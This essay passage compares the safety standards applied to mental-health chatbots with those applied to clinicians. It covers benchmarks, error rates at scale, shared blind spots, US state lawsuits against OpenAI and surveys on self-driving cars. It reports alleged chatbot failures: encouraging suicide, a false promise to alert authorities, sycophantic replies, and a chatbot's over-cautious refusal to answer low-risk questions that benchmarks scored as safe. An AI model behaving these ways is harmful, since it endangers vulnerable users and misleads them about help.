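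Such tests are weak because models soon pass them. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and three versions of GPT-5 gave safe replies to plainly dangerous requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders at least 99.9% of the time. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce, in which leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with related tasks, such as creative writing, when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test of explicit encouragement would not detect this problem.

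Tests of this kind can also reward a chatbot for saying too little. On 30 questions that clinicians had graded by risk, Ash gave direct answers to only 5% of those in the lowest-risk group, compared with 100% for the GPT-5 models. The summary by Stamatis and colleagues groups direct answers with "enabling or harmful content", which makes Ash's failure to answer low-risk questions directly look like a safety advantage. One model on DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that checked only for harmful text would pass every empty response.

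Most clinicians would probably agree that a chatbot has also clearly failed if it doesn't reply to someone who says they intend to kill themselves, or replies without offering a way to reach human help. A list of clear failures that includes these omissions could serve as a minimum standard, with separate scores for the more disputed qualities.

### Measuring what happens to users

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement is about facts. One expected cold replies to drive people away, and another considered it essential to remind users that they were talking to an AI. Researchers could test how those choices affect users.

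Crisis lines already have some evidence of this kind. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a research review, found nine studies of telephone crisis support, all reporting less suicidal distress after the call. The results are encouraging but don't show how much the calls helped, because people tend to call when they feel worst and some would have felt better anyway. Measuring the effect of the calls themselves would require a comparison group.

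Evidence on chatbot outcomes is most limited for the people most at risk. Moore and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of a language model as a therapist. The chatbot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did, but the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians reviewed every message it sent.

A trial could test a single disputed choice, such as whether to remind users who mention suicidal thoughts that they are talking to an AI. Half of these users would get a reply with the reminder, and the other half would get the same reply without it. Researchers would then ask whether each user had contacted a person or a service within a week. If 10% did so in one group and 12% in the other, the trial would need about 3,800 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot company could recruit that many people, but a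 trial that counted deaths would need far more.

Expert disagreement makes such a trial easier to justify, because each group gets a reply that some psychiatrists consider good practice. Users would still have to consent, and anyone in immediate danger would need help whichever group they were in. Researchers would have to follow up people who stop using the chatbot, since they may have found help or stopped looking for it.

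The psychiatrists could still disagree after seeing the results. If reminders led more people to seek human help but also left more people feeling rejected at the end of the conversation, the psychiatrists would have to decide how much each effect matters.

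## Whether the same error rate means the same harm

Suppose psychiatrists agreed on what counts as a bad reply, and a chatbot gave bad replies exactly as often as therapists do. The chatbot could still do more or less harm than the therapists. An error rate doesn't measure how many people a system reaches, which people it fails, how the failures affect those people, or who is accountable for the failures.

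### How many people a small failure rate reaches

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This matches Insel's figure of 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT failed 1% of them, it would fail 12,000 people a week.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure a lot. For example, if the company's detection system wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 users, those false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%. The system probably also misses some people who are at risk.

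A large number of failures does not necessarily make the chatbot worse than clinicians. If clinicians saw the same 1.2 million people and failed 1% of them, they would also fail 12,000. The harm would be the same, even if the public blamed one company for the chatbot's failures and never heard about the clinicians' failures.

Halving a failure rate prevents more failures when more people are served. A therapist who sees 100 at-risk people a year and fails 1% of them would prevent one failure every two years by halving that rate. If a $1,000 course achieved this, it would cost $2,000 per failure prevented in its first year. The chatbot's developer would prevent about 312,000 failures a year by halving the same rate, so a $6 million fix would cost about $19 per failure prevented in its first year. A rule such as ALARP, which weighs each further safety measure against its cost, would therefore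 require a much lower failure rate from the developer than from the therapist.

The harm from a 1% error rate per reply also depends on how many replies each person receives, and some people exchange far more messages with a chatbot than they would with a therapist. If 1% of replies are bad and the failures are independent, someone who receives 50 replies while at risk has about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad one. A benchmark that scored single replies would still give this chatbot 99%. A later reply can make up for a missed question, but it may come too late to undo a harmful suggestion.

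### A thousand blind spots or one

Imagine 100,000 people at risk, divided into ten equal groups by how they show distress. Each of 1,000 clinicians sees 100 of these people, ten from each group, and overlooks everyone in one group. A different 100 clinicians overlook each group. A single model sees all 100,000 people and also overlooks one group.

| | 1,000 clinicians | One model |
|---|---|---|
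| People missed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed in the model's blind-spot group | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Missed in each other group | 1,000 of 10,000 | None |
| Still missed after a second opinion of the same kind | About 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Blind spots to repair | 1,000 | 1 |

The error rate is 10% in both columns, but the model misses the people in its blind spot every time they try. A second clinician would catch about nine in ten of the people the first one missed.

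An overall error rate can hide such a blind spot. If the overlooked group made up 1% of users, failing all of them would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. A test would need about 300 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of including even one person from that group, and many more to measure how the model performs for the group. Developers should therefore deliberately collect test cases from small groups and report results for each group.

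Real differences are probably less extreme, because clinicians' blind spots overlap. A model's errors also vary within a group. The *Complaint* against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites a study in which two people described nearly identical symptoms of a bleed around the brain to an AI. The AI told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Who gets the bad answer may therefore depend on small differences in wording or on chance.

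An error shared by all of a model's users can be fixed for all of them at once. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 safety work led to 65% fewer replies about suicide and self-harm that broke its own policy in real use. But a bad update spreads just as fast. The Florida complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, one of its earlier models, had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A hospital can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few patients first, while it can still go back to the old version.

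### Failing to notice and encouraging

Many tests would count one failure each for a clinician who overlooks someone's suicidal thoughts and a chatbot that encourages them. The clinician's error leaves the person without help, while the chatbot's may put the person in more danger than before the conversation.

The Florida complaint makes this distinction in its account of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. It alleges that ChatGPT promoted and aided his suicide rather than merely responding to him. In another case, it alleges that ChatGPT promised a man it would alert the authorities if he described specific plans, and that no alert followed. Such a false promise can do harm even if the chatbot recognises the danger, because the person may believe help is coming.

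These errors need to be weighted by how harmful they are, as missed cases and false alarms are when calculating net benefit. Suppose clinicians and a chatbot each fail 100 of 10,000 people at risk, an error rate of 1%. The clinicians' failures are all missed warnings. So are 90 of the chatbot's, but in the other 10 it encourages the person. If encouragement is 20 times as harmful as a missed warning, the chatbot does as much harm as 290 missed warnings (90 + 10 × 20), nearly three times the clinicians' total.

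### Who answers for a failure

After a serious mistake, colleagues can question a clinician, a licensing body can discipline them, and the patient's family can sue. Nobody can do these things to a chatbot, but people can sue the company that makes it.

At least ten US states had sued OpenAI by the end of November 2026. Florida sued first, in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). California followed in November. Its suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also mentions dozens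 of private suits and one by British Columbia.

Florida claims that ChatGPT is defective on three grounds: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have used a safer design. Florida also claims that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to take "all reasonable precautions". The state does not argue that ChatGPT performs worse than a clinician, and if a court accepts these tests, OpenAI could not defend itself simply by showing that therapists make as many mistakes. Evidence that another chatbot is safer would matter more, since it would suggest that a better design was feasible.

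The complaint compares ChatGPT with people only once, and those people are patients rather than professionals. It cites a finding that people who used AI to identify a medical condition were wrong as often as people who tried without it. This suggests that the AI didn't help on average, not that it left people worse off than they would have been without it, although Florida presents the finding as evidence of danger.

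OpenAI's advertising could still introduce a human standard. The complaint quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Consumers who believe that could reasonably expect ChatGPT to be as safe as an expert.

As Levy describes them, the October suits also concern harm and deception. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to die by suicide while pretending to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. In reply, OpenAI compares ChatGPT with its competitors, saying it has protections for young people that "many other AI products lack".

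These suits weaken the claim that nobody answers for a chatbot's errors. Florida is suing Altman personally as well as the company. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total would grow with the number of people affected. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A chatbot may be easier to investigate than a clinician, because the company often has a record of every word, while a clinician usually leaves only notes.

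The difference in responsibility is therefore a reason to make companies keep records, explain failures and compensate people, but it does not show how low a chatbot's error rate should be. If a company already compensates people for the harm its chatbot causes, requiring the chatbot to make fewer errors than clinicians needs some other justification.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

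Surveys about self-driving cars show that people want machines to be much safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it, half about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

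In a later experiment, 1,925 people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They set a higher standard for the car, but they also wanted most of the same improvement over the average driver from humans.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, used a less direct method with 499 people in China. Some judged whether various accident risks would be acceptable from human-driven cars, and the rest judged the same risks from self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted. By this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

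Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, found a similar ratio in South Korea and also compared the answers with actual road deaths. The table gives deaths per million people a year.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
| Risk from human-driven cars that half of respondents accept | 10 | 2.1 |
| Risk from self-driving cars that half of respondents accept | 2.2 | 0.5 |

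The ratio of four or five is measured against the risk people say they would accept from human drivers, which is far below the risk they live with. If self-driving cars were five times as safe as South Korean drivers are, they would still cause 17 deaths per million people a year, almost eight times the level that half of the respondents accept. Taken literally, these answers would also rule out human driving. For convenience, people evidently tolerate risks that they reject in a questionnaire.

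### Reasons that justify the demand and reasons that only explain it

Shariff and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded safer machines. In the first survey, the typical respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. A driver who really is that safe has good reason to refuse a car that is only slightly better than average. But most people cannot be much safer than the typical driver, so this belief explains the public's demand without justifying it.

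Overconfidence does not fully explain this either. After learning about this common bias, people lowered their average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly.

Distrust seems to be part of the reason. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the self-driving car's risks less acceptable, and lower trust accounted for this better than fear or dread did. But the students rated trust and acceptability in the same questionnaire, so the study cannot firmly establish which caused the other.

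Nobody knows a new machine's safety exactly, and this uncertainty justifies requiring its measured error rate to be lower than the human rate by some margin. Distrust alone does not justify a stricter standard for a machine that really is as safe as a person. Suppose clinicians fail 1.8% of people at risk, a figure researchers know from long experience, and a chatbot fails 10 of 1,000 people in a test. Its measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The chatbot therefore has to look almost twice as safe as the clinicians before a regulator can be confident that it is no worse. With 10,000 people in the test, a measured rate of about 1.5% would be enough, so the margin should shrink as evidence accumulates.

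Shariff and colleagues also discuss betrayal aversion, people's especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect them. In one experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. That preference makes sense only if harm from the vaccine is at least 100 times as bad as being left unprotected. That could be true if few unprotected people would catch the disease, but otherwise the preference exposes people to more danger. Someone who wants a chatbot never to encourage suicide, even if it misses many more warning signs as a result, faces the same choice and should be able to say roughly how many more they would accept.

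Even an unjustified demand can affect how much good a machine does. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, a research organisation, that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars can save those lives only if people are willing to use them. Chatbots present almost the opposite problem, since millions of people already use them for psychological support without proof that they are safe. None of these surveys asked about mental health, where the alternative to the machine may be no support at all.

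### Counting the differences as harms

A defender of the relative standard can accept most of these differences and still compare AI with clinicians, by comparing harm instead of error rates. If w is how many times worse encouragement is than a missed warning, then for the same group of people:

Harm = missed warnings + w × cases of encouragement

In the earlier example, w was 20 and the clinicians missed 100 warnings. A chatbot that encouraged two people would do less harm than the clinicians if it missed fewer than 60. A fuller version would add terms for false alarms, needless detention and any other harm either side causes. This weighting also answers the charge of a double standard, because the same weights apply to the clinicians.

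This comparison needs no separate penalty for scale, as long as the chatbot and the clinicians serve the same people. If the chatbot also reaches people who would otherwise have no help, its results for them should be compared with getting no help. Shared errors need an extra rule, because total harm doesn't show who is harmed. A hospital could require that no group of patients does worse with the AI than with clinicians. The model with one blind spot would fail this test because it misses every patient in one group, while clinicians miss only 10% of that group. The hospital could still use the model for the other nine groups if it can identify patients in the tenth group in advance.

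This reply is convincing for missed warnings and false alarms, where hospitals already have to trade one harm against another, but weaker for encouragement. A doctor who urged a patient to die could not excuse it by showing that the same practice had saved ten others, and many people would judge a chatbot's developer the same way. Those people can consistently compare the AI with clinicians on missed warnings while setting a fixed limit on encouragement.

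That limit would have to be extremely low. A limit of 1 in 100,000 people at risk would still allow 12 cases a week among ChatGPT's 1.2 million. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a developer would need about 300,000 representative test conversations, each with a different simulated user, with no cases of encouragement.
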